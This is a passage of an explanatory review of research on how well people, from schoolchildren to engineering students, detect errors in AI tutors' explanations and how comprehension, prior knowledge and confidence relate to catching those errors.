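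The effect extends beyond written text. Salzmann, Walther and Kaspar (2025), in *A new dimension of simplified science communication*, showed 179 people animated summaries of studies, some in plain language and some in the style of a scientific abstract. The plain summaries were easier to understand, and viewers found them more credible and felt better able to evaluate the studies. They note, though, that in some other experiments people found texts more credible when they had scientific features such as references and details of methods. An AI explanation can combine plain wording with references, so it could gain credibility from both.

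These experiments measured people's confidence, not how many errors they caught. A reader who feels able to judge a medical claim might judge it well, but she is also less inclined to ask someone who could correct her if she is wrong.

### Knowing the parts and knowing how they work

People also overestimate how well they understand things they have known about for years. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. As Gaviria and Corredor (2024) describe in *Understanding, fast and shallow*, participants rated how well they understood how 48 things work, such as zips and can openers. They then wrote a step-by-step explanation of four of them, answered a question that depended on the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell by roughly half a standard deviation after they had tried to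 explain. People overestimated their grasp of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

Psychologists still disagree about why people overestimate their understanding. People who can name the main parts of a device may assume that they know how the parts work together. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* raises the possibility that they also confuse knowing how to use something with knowing how it works. More education does not necessarily help. According to Gaviria and Corredor, graduates overestimate their ability to explain topics from their own field of study.

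Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the same illusion in people who were learning how an AI system makes its decisions. Participants imagined lending money through a website. A researcher supervised 40 of them by video call, and the other 107 worked alone online. An AI system predicted how likely each borrower was to default. The average risk was 32%, and coloured shading showed how far each fact about a borrower moved the prediction above or below that average. For one borrower, having three or more dependants lowered the predicted risk by 7 percentage points.

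Participants explored these explanations, wrote down how they thought the system worked, took a test in which they predicted its output for new borrowers, and finally saw their results. After each stage they rated their understanding from 1 to 7, where 4 meant they understood which facts mattered more than others.

| Average rating after | Supervised | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing predictions without explanations | not asked | 4.33 |
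| Exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Writing down how the system works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Taking the test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing the test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

Online participants already rated themselves above the midpoint after five minutes or less with a table of predictions without explanations. The explanations raised their ratings further, but they averaged only 2.66 correct answers out of 8 on the test, compared with 2.85 for the supervised group and 1.86 expected from guessing. The online group spent less than half as long exploring the explanations as the supervised group, and their predictions were further off, yet they were more confident in their answers.

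Chromik and colleagues did not test participants with false explanations, so their study shows that people misjudged how well they understood the system, but not that they would have missed an error. Someone who can't explain how a zip works may still reject a false claim about zips. But the way participants filled gaps in what they had seen suggests how they could miss errors. Some remembered simple rules, such as that self-employed people in rural areas are high-risk, and overlooked that other facts about the borrower also mattered.

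*Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) reports a similar pattern for several ways of explaining an AI system. People found explanations easiest when they understood what the explanation stated but poorly understood what it left unspecified. If that holds more widely, how easy an explanation feels is a poor guide to whether it leaves out something important. The screening reply is easy to follow partly because it omits how many healthy people test positive.

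### Whether the feeling can become more accurate

One might reply that people in these experiments judged their understanding too soon or without practice, and that a delay, a test or some training would make the feeling more reliable.

The results of Chromik and colleagues offer limited support for testing. Taking the test hardly changed people's ratings, and most online participants lowered them only after seeing the correct answers. Someone who tests herself on an AI explanation may have no independent answers to compare with hers. If she asks the same AI system to mark her work, it may repeat its mistake and tell her that 99% is correct.

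Trying to explain a topic does lower people's ratings of their own understanding, at least when they put in the effort, as the supervised participants did. But the lower ratings are not necessarily more accurate. In *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, Meyers and colleagues (2023) asked people to explain one thing and then rate their understanding of others. People who had tried to explain how a zip works also said they knew less about how snow forms. Explaining may therefore make people more modest in general without showing them which topics they have misunderstood.

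Attempts to warn or train people have had mixed results. Salzmann and colleagues showed some participants a video meant to counter the effect of easy wording, but it did not change how they evaluated the studies. Earlier warnings that a topic was complex or controversial had only partly reduced the effect. Koch describes an experiment by Li and colleagues in which people's confidence in their own judgements followed the confidence an AI system expressed, even after they had stopped using it. Immediate feedback weakened this influence but did not remove it. Koch also cites work by von Zahn and colleagues in which explanations helped people judge their own abilities when they could see where the AI's reasoning differed from theirs.

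Readers may judge what they have learned more accurately after a delay, because everything seems familiar just after reading, whereas a day later they have to recall the content and may find that they can't. But a delay would not expose a false explanation that a reader remembers well. A week after reading the screening reply, the patient may easily recall the 99% and the argument for it, and correctly conclude that she has learned what the AI told her.

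The same is true of the trainee teachers who watched the video that taught incorrect physics. They had good reason to feel that they had learned something, because they could answer questions the way the video had taught them to. If they had judged more accurately how much they had taken in, they would have been just as confident. To discover the error, they needed a question that the video's account of force would lead them to answer wrongly, such as whether a puck sliding on frictionless ice ever runs out of force and stops. They also needed a trustworthy source for the correct answer.

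## How many errors do learners catch in an AI tutor's explanations?

Learners who studied statistics with a chatbot reported about 15% of the errors that researchers had planted in its replies. Engineering students who judged AI-written solutions one at a time rejected 92% of the wrong ones. The groups differed in several ways, but the best-supported explanation for the gap is that the engineering students had already studied the material.

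### Learning from a chatbot that makes mistakes

The trainee teachers who watched the misleading physics video had nothing to compare it with. In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* (2025), Li, Song and colleagues gave participants an online textbook and access to search engines. They built an introductory statistics chatbot, put it in a learning environment like Coursera's, and programmed it to make specific factual errors about the topics participants were learning. Participants worked through practice problems and asked the chatbot for help when they wanted it.

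In a study of 177 college students and adult learners, participants had only about a 15% chance of successfully reporting an error, even though every reply had a button for reporting problems and the researchers paid a small bonus to encourage its use. These figures come from Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), a release from the university where Li teaches.

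The errors also greatly lowered practice scores. Participants who encountered them got 25–30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60–66% on the same problems for a group whose chatbot made no errors. A single false rule can have this effect, since a learner who had picked up the rule behind the screening reply, for example, would get every practice problem of that kind wrong.

The practice results suggest that participants missed most of the errors they didn't report, rather than noticing them and not bothering to press the button. Someone who had noticed an error would have had little reason to use it in her answer. But participants got more than 15% of the problems right, so some of them may have noticed an error without reporting it, or solved the problem without the chatbot's help.

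The study was quasi-experimental, meaning it lacked full random assignment. Li and colleagues estimated the effects of the errors with a statistical method called Bayesian causal inference. They found that undetected errors harmed learning and self-efficacy, a person's belief that she can do the task. The trainee teachers, by contrast, felt as confident after the wrong video as others did after the correct one. Perhaps the statistics learners lost confidence because they struggled with practice problems.

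Surveys and interviews suggested some reasons why participants missed so many errors. Some checked a reply only if it conflicted with what they already knew. This can work for experts, because a false statement in their field will usually conflict with something they know. Beginners may know too little to notice a conflict, so they may not check the replies they should. Other participants assumed that the chatbot knew better than they did, especially when the topic was new to them.

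The learners probably knew that chatbots can be wrong. In *I would have completely trusted the LLM's response*, Li, Liu and colleagues studied 19 high-school students on a summer course. Before a lesson on AI errors, all of them said they knew language models could be inaccurate. Their knowledge of such errors did not match how they guarded against them in practice.

Participants who trusted the statistics chatbot less reported its errors correctly more often. That could mean that they were more discerning or only that they were readier to object, and the 15% does not settle how discerning the participants were as a group. If they also reported 1% of the correct replies, their sensitivity (d') would be about 1.3. If they reported 5%, it would be 0.6, and if they reported 15%, it would be zero. (In a follow-up, Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative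 Pedagogical Chatbots*, tried shorter replies and stated uncertainty, with partial success.)

According to Stevens News, people with less experience of chatbots and people whose first language was not English were less likely to report errors, but the errors lowered practice results most among women and people who knew less statistics. Knowing some statistics may have protected people's results because they could overlook a mistake in the chatbot's reply and still solve the problem their own way. The language difference fits the idea that people who follow an explanation more easily catch more of its errors, though non-native speakers may also have doubted their own reading before they doubted the chatbot. These differences need repeating before anyone relies on them, because the study split 177 people into several overlapping groups.

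### Judging finished solutions

Deutsch and Oca (2026), in *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, gave students a much simpler task. They first collected real mistakes by showing a screenshot of each physics question 100 times to GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since replaced. The model chose the right answer 76% of the time on 20 questions from a standard test of basic mechanics, and 57% of the time on 26 questions about electricity and magnetism.

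They then showed 38 engineering students four multiple-choice questions, each with the model's answer and a brief rationale. Two of the answers were wrong. The model had given each wrong answer in most of its 100 attempts at the question, so a student who asked it again would usually have got the same mistake. All the students had taken or were taking a relevant course. They said whether each solution was correct and how confident they were, and were not allowed to use AI.

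In mechanics, 36 of the 38 students rejected the wrong solution and 4 rejected the correct one. In electricity and magnetism, 34 rejected the wrong solution and 12 rejected the correct one. Across both topics, the hit rate was 92% (70 of 76) and the false alarm rate was 21% (16 of 76). This gives a sensitivity (d') of about 2.2, well above Ana's in the earlier table. The bias (c) was about −0.3, so the students were slightly inclined to call a solution wrong. Their sensitivity was higher in mechanics (about 2.9) than in electricity and magnetism (about 1.7).

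The paper's table and discussion show that students did better on the wrong solutions than on the correct ones, though one sentence in the paper states the reverse. Deutsch and Oca also conclude that engineering students do not reliably detect such errors, which is a pessimistic reading of 92%. But that figure comes from only two wrong solutions and 38 volunteers from one university, and two harder questions could have produced a very different result.

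Deutsch and Oca also report that students who used AI more often were worse at detecting errors (a rank correlation of −0.36). But they calculated this from the number of correct judgements across all four solutions, and 16 of the students' 22 wrong judgements were rejections of correct solutions. Frequent users may therefore have scored lower mainly because they were too suspicious of correct solutions rather than because they missed errors.

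Students' confidence was no better a guide to their accuracy here than in the experiments on the illusion of knowing. Most students were highly confident in their judgment of a solution, whether it was right or wrong. In several of the six cases where a student accepted a wrong solution, the student was highly confident.

### Knowing the material

The statistics learners were new to their topic, while the engineers had covered theirs in class. This difference in prior knowledge has more direct evidence from studies of AI explanations than the other possible reasons for the gap between 15% and 92%.

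Dahlkemper, Lahme and Klein (2023), in *How do physics students evaluate artificial intelligence responses on comprehension questions?*, asked 102 first- and second-year physics students to rate four answers to each of three questions. For each question, the researchers had written one correct answer, and ChatGPT had written three that were wrong, incomplete or misleading. The students believed that ChatGPT had written all four.

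Most of the students had worked through the first question, on rolling motion, a few weeks earlier. The second applied what they had recently learned about waves. On both, they rated the correct answer as the most scientifically accurate. The third asked why scraps of paper gather in the middle of the bottom of a glass after someone stirs the water, a problem most of them had never studied. On this question, they rated one of ChatGPT's faulty answers as highly as the correct one. They could not use the quality of the writing to tell right answers from wrong ones, because they found them about equally well written.

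The unfamiliar question was also the hardest, so difficulty could explain part of the result. But students who expected to score well on a question saw a bigger difference between its correct answer and ChatGPT's, which suggests knowledge mattered too.

In *When the robotic Maths tutor is wrong*, Helal, Holthaus and colleagues found a stronger pattern among 77 schoolchildren aged roughly 7 to 11. At the children's school in Hatfield, England, a robot called Pepper read out maths questions from the Year 3 curriculum. The children wrote down their answers, and Pepper then gave an answer and explanation from GPT-3.5, a model that is now very old. The children rated each reply on a scale of five faces, from wrong to correct. About half of the replies were wrong or partly wrong.

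Overall, the children rejected 72% of the wrong replies and 17% of the correct ones, a sensitivity of about 1.6. The published counts show how much depended on whether a child had solved the problem herself:

| | Rejected wrong replies | Rejected correct replies | Sensitivity (d') |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child had solved the problem | 81% (176 of 217) | 4% (22 of 533) | 2.6 |
| Child had not solved it | 64% (156 of 243) | 44% (108 of 248) | 0.5 |

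Helal and colleagues emphasise that children who knew the answer caught more errors, 81% against 72% overall. The difference in false alarms was far larger. Children who had got the problem wrong rejected nearly half of Pepper's correct replies, so their 64% hit rate greatly overstates how well they could detect errors. Many of them may have rejected any answer that differed from their own. They would then have caught the robot's mistakes whenever these differed from their own, but would also have rejected its correct replies.

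The comparison is imperfect because children who solve a problem may be better at maths in general, or the problem may have been easy. Older children were no better than younger ones at judging Pepper, although all of them had Year 3 questions. The children also sat in groups of up to 20. After each mistake, the robot apologised and gave the correct answer, which repeatedly reminded them that it could be wrong.

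Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Hallucinate*, tested the role of knowledge in an experiment with 252 people, who worked on twelve maths problems in an online tutoring system. The researchers randomly assigned them to receive AI-written feedback that was always correct, wrong half the time or always wrong, or to receive no feedback. People rated the feedback as less accurate when more of it was wrong, and those who had scored well on a test beforehand were better at recognising wrong feedback. Knowledge was not randomly assigned, so people who scored well may also have differed in other ways, such as how carefully they read.

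Li concludes from her results that teachers might hold back chatbots until students have learned the basics. The evidence on prior knowledge supports her, but none of these researchers compared students who got the same chatbot early in a course with students who got it late.

### Judging as the main task

The engineers' only task was to judge. The statistics learners also knew that they should report problems, so their detection was not completely spontaneous, but they had another task as well.

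Whether people are learning from an explanation or judging it probably affects how many errors they catch. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) points out that people who use AI to get something done are usually not trying to evaluate whether it is right, and that in cooperative conversation people seldom assess the truth of what they hear unless something prompts them to. In the Moses experiments, which come close to a direct test, people accepted about twice as many errors when answering questions as when judging statements. None of the AI tutor studies described here randomly assigned some people to learn from an explanation and others to judge it, so the size of the effect with AI tutors is unknown.

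Telling people to judge does not guarantee a result like 92%, even when they know the facts. The Conversation describes an experiment in which people read stories one sentence at a time and decided whether each contained an error. They caught about 30% of the errors, although they should have known enough to catch at least 70%. A story, like a long chatbot reply, contains many claims that could be wrong. The engineers had only one answer to check at a time, and could solve the problem themselves to see whether they got the same letter.

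### How common the errors were

Half of the solutions that the engineers judged were wrong, which is far more than a student would normally see. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) found errors in about 7% of 2,389 pieces of AI feedback on a practice statistics exam. If 7% of solutions were wrong, students with the engineers' hit and false alarm rates would reject about three correct solutions for every wrong one they caught.

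In trivia experiments by Bottoms and colleagues, people caught a smaller share of errors when errors were rare. People searching images also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) calls the prevalence effect and examines with pictures of blood cells. The closest evidence with AI is about how much people use it rather than how many errors they detect. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people worked with an AI system that got 10%, 30% or 50% of its diagrams wrong. People used it less when they saw more errors. Learners who don't notice a tutor's errors have no such reason to become more careful unless someone points the errors out, as Pepper did.

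The rarity of errors probably doesn't explain the whole gap. If the statistics learners had been as discerning as the engineers, with a sensitivity of 2.2, and only more reluctant to object, they would have had to object to fewer than 1 correct reply in 1,000 to catch only 15% of the errors. They could have been that reluctant, since objecting meant pressing a button in the middle of a lesson, but their poor practice results suggest that they believed many of the errors.

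### What counted as catching an error

Some of the gap must come from the difference in test format, but we can't determine how much from these studies. The engineers had to answer yes or no to every question, so one who guessed would have rejected half of the wrong solutions, whereas a statistics learner who did nothing would have scored zero.

Blanchard and colleagues separate three things that such scores tend to mix together: scepticism (recognising that a reply may need checking), verification (checking it against another source) and reliance (letting it affect a decision). A learner can doubt a reply and still use it, or check it and still miss the error. All 18 studies in their table of research on AI advice examined reliance, but by their count only six examined verification and two examined scepticism. The 15% for the statistics learners reflects several steps, because they had to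 become suspicious, find the error and report it.

Detection also depends on whether people are judging the answer or the explanation. Of the 13 questions GPT-3.5 got wrong for the robot study, four had a correct answer with an incorrect explanation and one had a partly correct answer. Helal and colleagues' "partly correct" category appears to consist of these five. Children who had solved the problem rejected 18% of these replies (32 of 177) and rated 62% correct. Children who had not solved it rejected 59% (71 of 120), but they also rejected many entirely correct replies.

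So the children who did best at spotting wrong answers mostly accepted faulty explanations when they came with correct answers. They were rating the robot's answer, which matched their own, so they had little reason to check the explanation. The engineers may have done the same. Their 92% shows that they could tell when the model had picked the wrong option, but they never had to say what was wrong with its reasoning. Checking the answer may not do much to protect a student who already knows it and wants to learn the method.

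### What people still learn from wrong explanations

Errors do not always stop people from learning. In Steinbach and colleagues' experiment, people whose feedback was always wrong improved more between the first and last tests than people who got no feedback. They also spent more time on the problems and reported more confusion. The researchers suggest that these people noticed the inaccuracies and thought harder as a result.

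That is plausible, but the group whose feedback was wrong half the time did not improve significantly more than the group without feedback. Perhaps people learn to work around a tutor that is always wrong, whereas one that is right half the time keeps enough of their trust to mislead them. The difference between these groups could also be chance. (The published summary contradicts itself about whether people found wrong feedback more or less useful.)

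*Math Education with Large Language Models* (Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues) also found that people learned from faulty explanations. Those who saw AI explanations with arithmetic errors and wrong final answers learned less than those who saw correct explanations, but more than those who saw only the correct answers.

These results are hard to reconcile with the collapse in the statistics learners' practice scores unless the kind of error matters. Suppose an AI tutor correctly divides 99 by 99 + 4,995 in the screening example but misplaces the decimal point and gets 19%. A learner who overlooks this has the wrong figure for this disease but has seen the right method and can use it on the next problem. The reply that gave 99% has no arithmetic errors but uses the wrong method, so the better she learns that method, the more problems she will get wrong.

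## Do readers who comprehend better catch more errors?

Readers who comprehend better seem to catch more errors, but the link is modest, and very few researchers have measured comprehension and error detection in the same people. For AI-written prose, a single dissertation comes closest to doing this. Other researchers have used students' marks in place of a comprehension test, or have planted errors in trivia questions and children's stories. Hardly anyone has checked whether readers understood the passage that contained the error.

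### What a modest link would look like

Suppose 100 people read the AI system's reply about the screening test. Sixty of them can restate it accurately, and 18 of those 60 notice that the 99% figure is wrong. Four of the 40 who cannot restate it notice the error.

Readers who comprehend the reply catch the error 30% of the time, three times as often as those who don't (10%). Of the 22 people who catch the error, 18 (82%) can restate the reply. But 42 of the 60 who comprehend the reply (70%) still miss the error.

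To find the correlation, multiply the two groups that fit the pattern (18 who comprehend and catch, 36 who do neither), subtract the product of the two that don't (42 and 4), and divide by the square root of the product of the four totals:

r = (18 × 36 − 42 × 4) / √(60 × 40 × 22 × 78) = 480 / 2,029 ≈ 0.24

The correlation between comprehension and detection cannot reach 1 here, because 60 people comprehend the reply and only 22 catch the error. Even if all 22 also comprehended the reply, the correlation would be just 0.43. So when few people catch an error, the correlation can be low even if good comprehenders catch it much more often than poor ones.

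The tripling may also reflect a greater readiness to reject any explanation, rather than a better ability to tell wrong explanations from correct ones. Suppose the same people also read a correct reply, and 10% of those who comprehend it reject it, compared with 2% of the others. Sensitivity (d') would then be about 0.8 in both groups.

### Errors in AI-written passages

Flores Cruz (2026), in *Detecting Error in AI-Generated Text*, tested whether people notice inconsistencies in informative passages generated by AI. Some participants read passages with internal errors and others read passages with external ones. In the first of two experiments, she also varied whether participants thought a human or an AI had written the passages, and gave a third group no information about the author.

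Who readers thought had written the text had no significant effect on their hit rates, sensitivity or response bias. If people check a text in much the same way whoever they think wrote it, older research on human-written texts applies to AI explanations better than one might expect.

Reading comprehension and working memory (the capacity to hold and use several pieces of information at once) both predicted how well participants detected errors. This is the most direct evidence that better comprehenders catch more errors in AI-written prose, but it needs to be replicated because it comes from exploratory analyses. Such analyses examine patterns the experiment was not designed to test, so they are more likely to produce coincidental findings.

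General reading comprehension also differs from comprehension of a particular passage. A lawyer who does well on reading tests may not follow an explanation of protein folding, while a weak reader who keeps bees may fully understand one about swarming. The patient in the screening example had understood the whole reply. Flores Cruz's finding suggests that good readers catch more errors, but not that readers who understand a particular explanation are more likely to catch the error in it.

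In the second experiment, Flores Cruz presented the words at 100, 300 or 600 per minute (most adults read at 200 to 300). She was testing two opposing predictions. Research on attitudes to computer systems suggests that people like fast ones, but cognitive psychology suggests that a fast pace may harm comprehension. Speed made no difference to participants' attitudes to AI. Participants who read at 100 words per minute had a higher hit rate than those who read at 600, but they were also more inclined to call passages inconsistent, and their sensitivity was no better.

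Flores Cruz concludes that the slower pace improved detection. The slow readers did catch more errors than the fast ones, but they objected more readily rather than more accurately, much as Ana did compared with Carla in the earlier table.

Older experiments on the Moses illusion also suggest that people can catch more errors without becoming more sensitive to them. *Depth of Processing and Semantic Anomalies*, a thesis on why people miss such errors, describes a 1997 experiment in which people missed 18.3% of them when told to be accurate and 32.9% when told to be quick as well, so taking one's time seemed to help. In another experiment, by Kamas, Reder and Ayers, people who only had to look for distortions caught more of them than people who also had to answer the questions, but they also made more mistakes, and their sensitivity was no better.

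The speed result also bears on whether better comprehension helps readers detect errors. Cognitive psychologists would expect people to understand less at 600 words per minute. If they did, their worse comprehension did not make them worse at telling inconsistent passages from consistent ones. However, each participant read at only one speed, and comparisons between separate groups can easily miss a small effect.

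### An AI answer in graded coursework

Most participants in these experiments have little reason to care whether they catch an error. Dang and Nguyen (2025), in *Distinguishing Fact from Fiction*, studied 211 students whose marks depended on catching one, and only 20% of them found it.

The students were in the second year of economics and management degrees at King's College London and were taking a compulsory course in econometrics, the statistics of economic data. In the fifth week, their coursework included an answer from ChatGPT 3.5 that contradicted what the course had taught. According to Innovation News Network's *Are we prepared for the looming shadow of AI hallucination?*, which Dang and Nguyen wrote, the question was worth 15% of the assessment grade, and the instructions were to judge the econometrics and ignore the style. The students also had plenty of material to consult. (A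 companion paper, *Student Attitudes and Skills in a World of AI Hallucinations*, states at one point that 20% failed to find the error, but elsewhere it gives 20% as the success rate.)

The students in this study had to find and explain what was wrong with a piece of prose on their own. That is much closer to the strict standard of detection than the task given to the engineering students, who rejected 92% of wrong solutions but only had to answer yes or no. The ChatGPT answer dates from August 2023, so current models would make different and probably subtler mistakes.

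Students were more likely to find the error if they had strong academic records, were good at interpretation, wrote well or were sceptical of AI. Skill at applying learned knowledge helped less. This fits the distinction between knowing a method and judging a claim. A student can learn to run a regression correctly without ever having to ask whether someone else's interpretation of the result makes sense. Dang and Nguyen also report that students often judge AI answers by their style and structure instead of verifying their content.

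None of these predictors measures whether the students understood the AI's answer. Interpretive skill is perhaps the closest, since it involves working out what a result means. Writing ability is harder to interpret because the students had to put the problem into words. A student who sensed that the answer was wrong but explained it badly may have lost credit that a better writer got.

The link with scepticism is also uncertain. All the students judged the same wrong answer, with no correct one for comparison, so sceptical students may only have been more likely to object to any answer. The attitude survey took place two months after the coursework, when students had already received the solutions and feedback on AI errors. If the measure of scepticism comes from that survey, finding the error may have made students sceptical, rather than scepticism helping them find it.

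Only 43 students answered the survey, and the companion paper contradicts itself about the results. Dang and Nguyen told some of the students how few of their classmates had found the error, and write that this made those students less confident that they could detect such errors themselves. But in the paper's table, that group's average confidence is 3.35 out of 4, compared with 1.69 for the others.

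By the final exam, students who had found the error did no better than those who had missed it. Dang and Nguyen credit the feedback with closing the gap. That may be right, but a single right-or-wrong question is a very rough measure of ability and could fail to predict exam results even if no gap had closed.

### Reading skill and nonsensical phrases

Psychologists have spent longer comparing how good and poor readers handle errors in ordinary sentences. In 2001, Hannon and Daneman asked people questions like the Moses one, such as which liner sank after hitting an iceberg in the Pacific (the *Titanic* sank in the Atlantic). According to *Depth of Processing and Semantic Anomalies*, they also measured how efficiently each person could retrieve stored knowledge and reason with it. People who scored low on this measure had more trouble when the wrong word closely resembled the right one. People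 with more working memory did better when the rest of the question strongly supported the wrong word.

In 2004 Hannon and Daneman compared error detection with scores on the Nelson-Denny, a standard reading test. They built on the "survivors problem", in which the reader has to say where to bury the survivors of a plane crash on the border between France and Spain. Barton and Sanford had found that only 33% of people noticed anything odd about burying survivors of a plane crash, but 80% noticed when the accident was a collision between bicycles. People expect survivors to be mentioned after a plane crash, so they hardly examine the word. In another of Barton and Sanford's experiments, detection dropped from 66% to 23% when "survivors" became "surviving dead". Most people miss the contradiction in that phrase because "dead" fits so well in a story about burial.

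People with high scores on the Nelson-Denny reading test were particularly good at noticing phrases that contradict themselves. Poorer readers seemed to judge a phrase by whether it suited the general scene. Hannon, Lennertz and Daneman (2007), in *Shallow semantic processing of text*, repeated the finding with sentences about a woman who was bouncing around after taking too many pills. "Tranquillizing stimulants" contradicts itself, but "stimulants" fits her behavior, so a reader who checks only the scene accepts the phrase.

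They also tracked readers' eye movements. Readers who later reported the problem spent no longer than usual on the phrase at first, but they spent longer rereading it. Those who missed the problem read the phrase much as they read a normal one. So the successful readers seem to have caught these errors slightly late, by rereading, and many of the others may never have felt that anything was wrong.

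This kind of skill would not necessarily help readers catch the error in the screening reply. None of its phrases contradicts itself, and a 99% chance of illness fits a scenario with a very accurate test.

### Children who miss contradictions

Studies of children give the clearest figures on the link. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *The Contributions of Language Skills and Comprehension Monitoring to Chinese Reading Comprehension*, tested 89 first-graders at a school in eastern China. The children decided whether each of nine short stories made sense. In one of the six that didn't make sense, a girl's favourite colour is blue, she wears blue every day, and she likes to have everything purple. Children got further marks for explaining what was wrong. They also answered questions about four other passages that were not designed to contain errors.

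Children who did better on the stories also tended to do better on the passages, with correlations of 0.22, 0.23, 0.38 and 0.47. Both tests were short, so chance affected the scores and lowered these correlations. The usual correction divides each correlation by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities, where 1 means no random error. The stories had a reliability of 0.65 and the passages between 0.67 and 0.72, so the corrected correlations run from about 0.33 to 0.71. The true relationship may therefore be considerably stronger than the raw correlations, at least for contradictions as simple as blue and purple.

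The distance between inconsistent details also makes a difference. *Online inference making and comprehension monitoring in children during reading* (Joseph, Wonnacott and Nation, 2021) describes an experiment by van der Schoot and colleagues, who gave 10- to 12-year-olds stories in which a character acts against an earlier description. Good and poor comprehenders both tended to slow down when the description was close by, but only the good comprehenders slowed down when it was further back. The results were not robust, since most held up across children but not across stories.

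*Children's comprehension monitoring of multiple situational dimensions of a narrative* gives a plausible reason for this pattern. A child cannot notice a contradiction unless the earlier information is available in memory when they reach the later sentence. Poor comprehenders may not have built a rich enough situation model, or may fail to reactivate it. If so, better comprehension would fairly directly improve error detection, and it would matter more the further apart an AI explanation's conflicting statements were.

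Better comprehenders also judge their own comprehension more accurately. In *Metacognitive Monitoring of Text Comprehension*, children with higher comprehension scores misjudged their performance less (a correlation of −0.53, controlling for school year). Part of this correlation arises simply because a child who gets nearly every question right has little room for overconfidence.

### What else could explain the link

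Prior knowledge is the most obvious alternative, since it can make an explanation both easier to follow and easier to refute. It could produce the whole link between comprehension and error detection. Suppose 44 of the 100 readers of the screening reply already know that the meaning of a positive result depends on how rare the disease is.

| Readers who caught the error | Can restate the reply | Cannot restate it |
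|---|---|---|
| Know that rarity matters | 18 of 36 (50%) | 4 of 8 (50%) |
| Do not know it | 0 of 24 | 0 of 16 |
| All readers | 18 of 60 (30%) | 4 of 40 (10%) |

The bottom row still shows the threefold difference and the correlation of 0.24. But among readers with the same knowledge, comprehension makes no difference. Comprehenders do better overall only because more of them have the knowledge (36 of 60, compared with 8 of 40 non-comprehenders).

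In a dissertation on ageing and the Moses illusion, Goring (2023) tested 114 young adults (average age 25) and 89 older adults (average age 66). The older adults caught more errors, and in a statistical analysis, crystallised intelligence (roughly, the knowledge a person has built up over a lifetime) accounted for the whole difference. The older adults also fell for more errors. Goring explains that they knew more of the facts, so they had more chances both to notice an error and to overlook one.

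Among the young adults, scores on a set of rational thinking tests were the best predictor, which suggests that a habit of questioning first answers can partly make up for knowing less. Goring compared rational thinking with crystallised intelligence and fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems). Her participants also did a reading comprehension task, but she did not include it in the comparison.

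General mental ability could also explain the link between comprehension and error detection. People with more working memory tend to do better on reading tests, and Flores Cruz found that they also catch more errors, as did Hannon and Daneman. Zhao and colleagues tried to rule out some shared causes by allowing for the children's vocabulary, grammar and knowledge of written characters. Detection and comprehension were still linked (a standardised coefficient of 0.23), but the link was only just statistically significant, and the researchers did not measure working memory or general intelligence. Detection in first grade did not independently predict comprehension in third grade.

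Zhao and colleagues also assume that noticing problems improves comprehension, because children who notice that something doesn't make sense can go back and sort it out. This view is common in research on children's reading and hard to dismiss. A correlation between comprehension and noticing problems would look the same whichever way the influence runs.

All of these explanations would make comprehension look more useful than it is, but a lack of variation in comprehension scores can make it look less useful. Suppose the AI system rewrites its reply so clearly that 90 of 100 readers can restate it, and that 27 of those 90 and 1 of the other 10 catch the error. The rates are still 30% and 10%, but the correlation falls from 0.24 to 0.13 because so few readers are unable to restate the reply. Current AI systems write clearly, so a study that tests only restatement may find almost no link for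 this reason alone. Scores would vary more if the questions required an inference.

The kind of error also matters. Comparisons of age groups suggest that detecting internal errors takes different abilities from detecting external ones. Tibken and colleagues (2023) asked younger and older adults to find inconsistencies in texts, and traced the differences between the groups to short-term memory, verbal intelligence and the ability to update working memory. In Goring's experiment, where the errors contradicted general knowledge, the age difference came from knowledge. A study that mixes the two kinds of error could easily find a moderate link between comprehension and error detection that isn't accurate for either kind.

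### An experiment that could separate these explanations

Researchers could separate these explanations by changing readers' knowledge and comprehension independently, instead of only measuring them. For example, participants could read a version of the screening reply that does the sum correctly but says the disease affects 1 person in 1,000, when the true figure is 1 in 100. The day before, a random half of them would learn the true figure among other medical facts. A random half, chosen independently of the first, would also get a short lesson on how positive results divide between ill and healthy people, which should help them understand the reply without revealing the error.

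If catching errors depends on knowledge, participants who learned the true figure should catch more of them whether or not they had the lesson. The lesson might instead help only those who had also learned the figure. Comprehension would then work by helping people use what they know, perhaps because a reader who isn't struggling with the calculation has more attention for the 1 in 1,000 figure. It's hard to see how the lesson could help anyone else, except by making them more suspicious.

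The same participants should also read an explanation with an internal error, such as one that gives the rate as 1 in 1,000 at the start and 1 in 100 at the end. They can catch this error without knowing the true rate, so if the lesson improves detection, the most likely reason is better comprehension. All participants would also need to read correct explanations so that the researchers could calculate sensitivity.

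Testing comprehension can interfere with error detection, because answering six questions about a passage makes a reader consider it a second time. Finding an error may also change how a reader answers the questions. The researchers could ask for the verdict first on half the passages and test comprehension first on the rest. They would have to mark the answers against the explanation rather than the facts, and leave out questions about the false statement, since a reader who rejected it might otherwise lose marks for being right.

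Such an experiment would also need about 134 readers to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.24. If the correlation shrank to 0.10 after researchers controlled for knowledge and general ability, the experiment would need about 780 readers, nearly four times as many as Dang and Nguyen had.

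## Can people who understand AI-written code find the bugs in it?

People who know a piece of code find more of its bugs than people seeing it for the first time. But beginners often know what a program is supposed to do and fail to notice that it does something else. They would still get full marks on some comprehension tests.

Code suits this question better than prose because researchers can run a program to see whether it works, and can plant a bug by changing a single character. The question also matters in practice. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Khomh, 2025) found that bugs are widespread in such code, and that functional bugs, where a program does the wrong thing, are among the most often reported.

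### A loop that stops one step early

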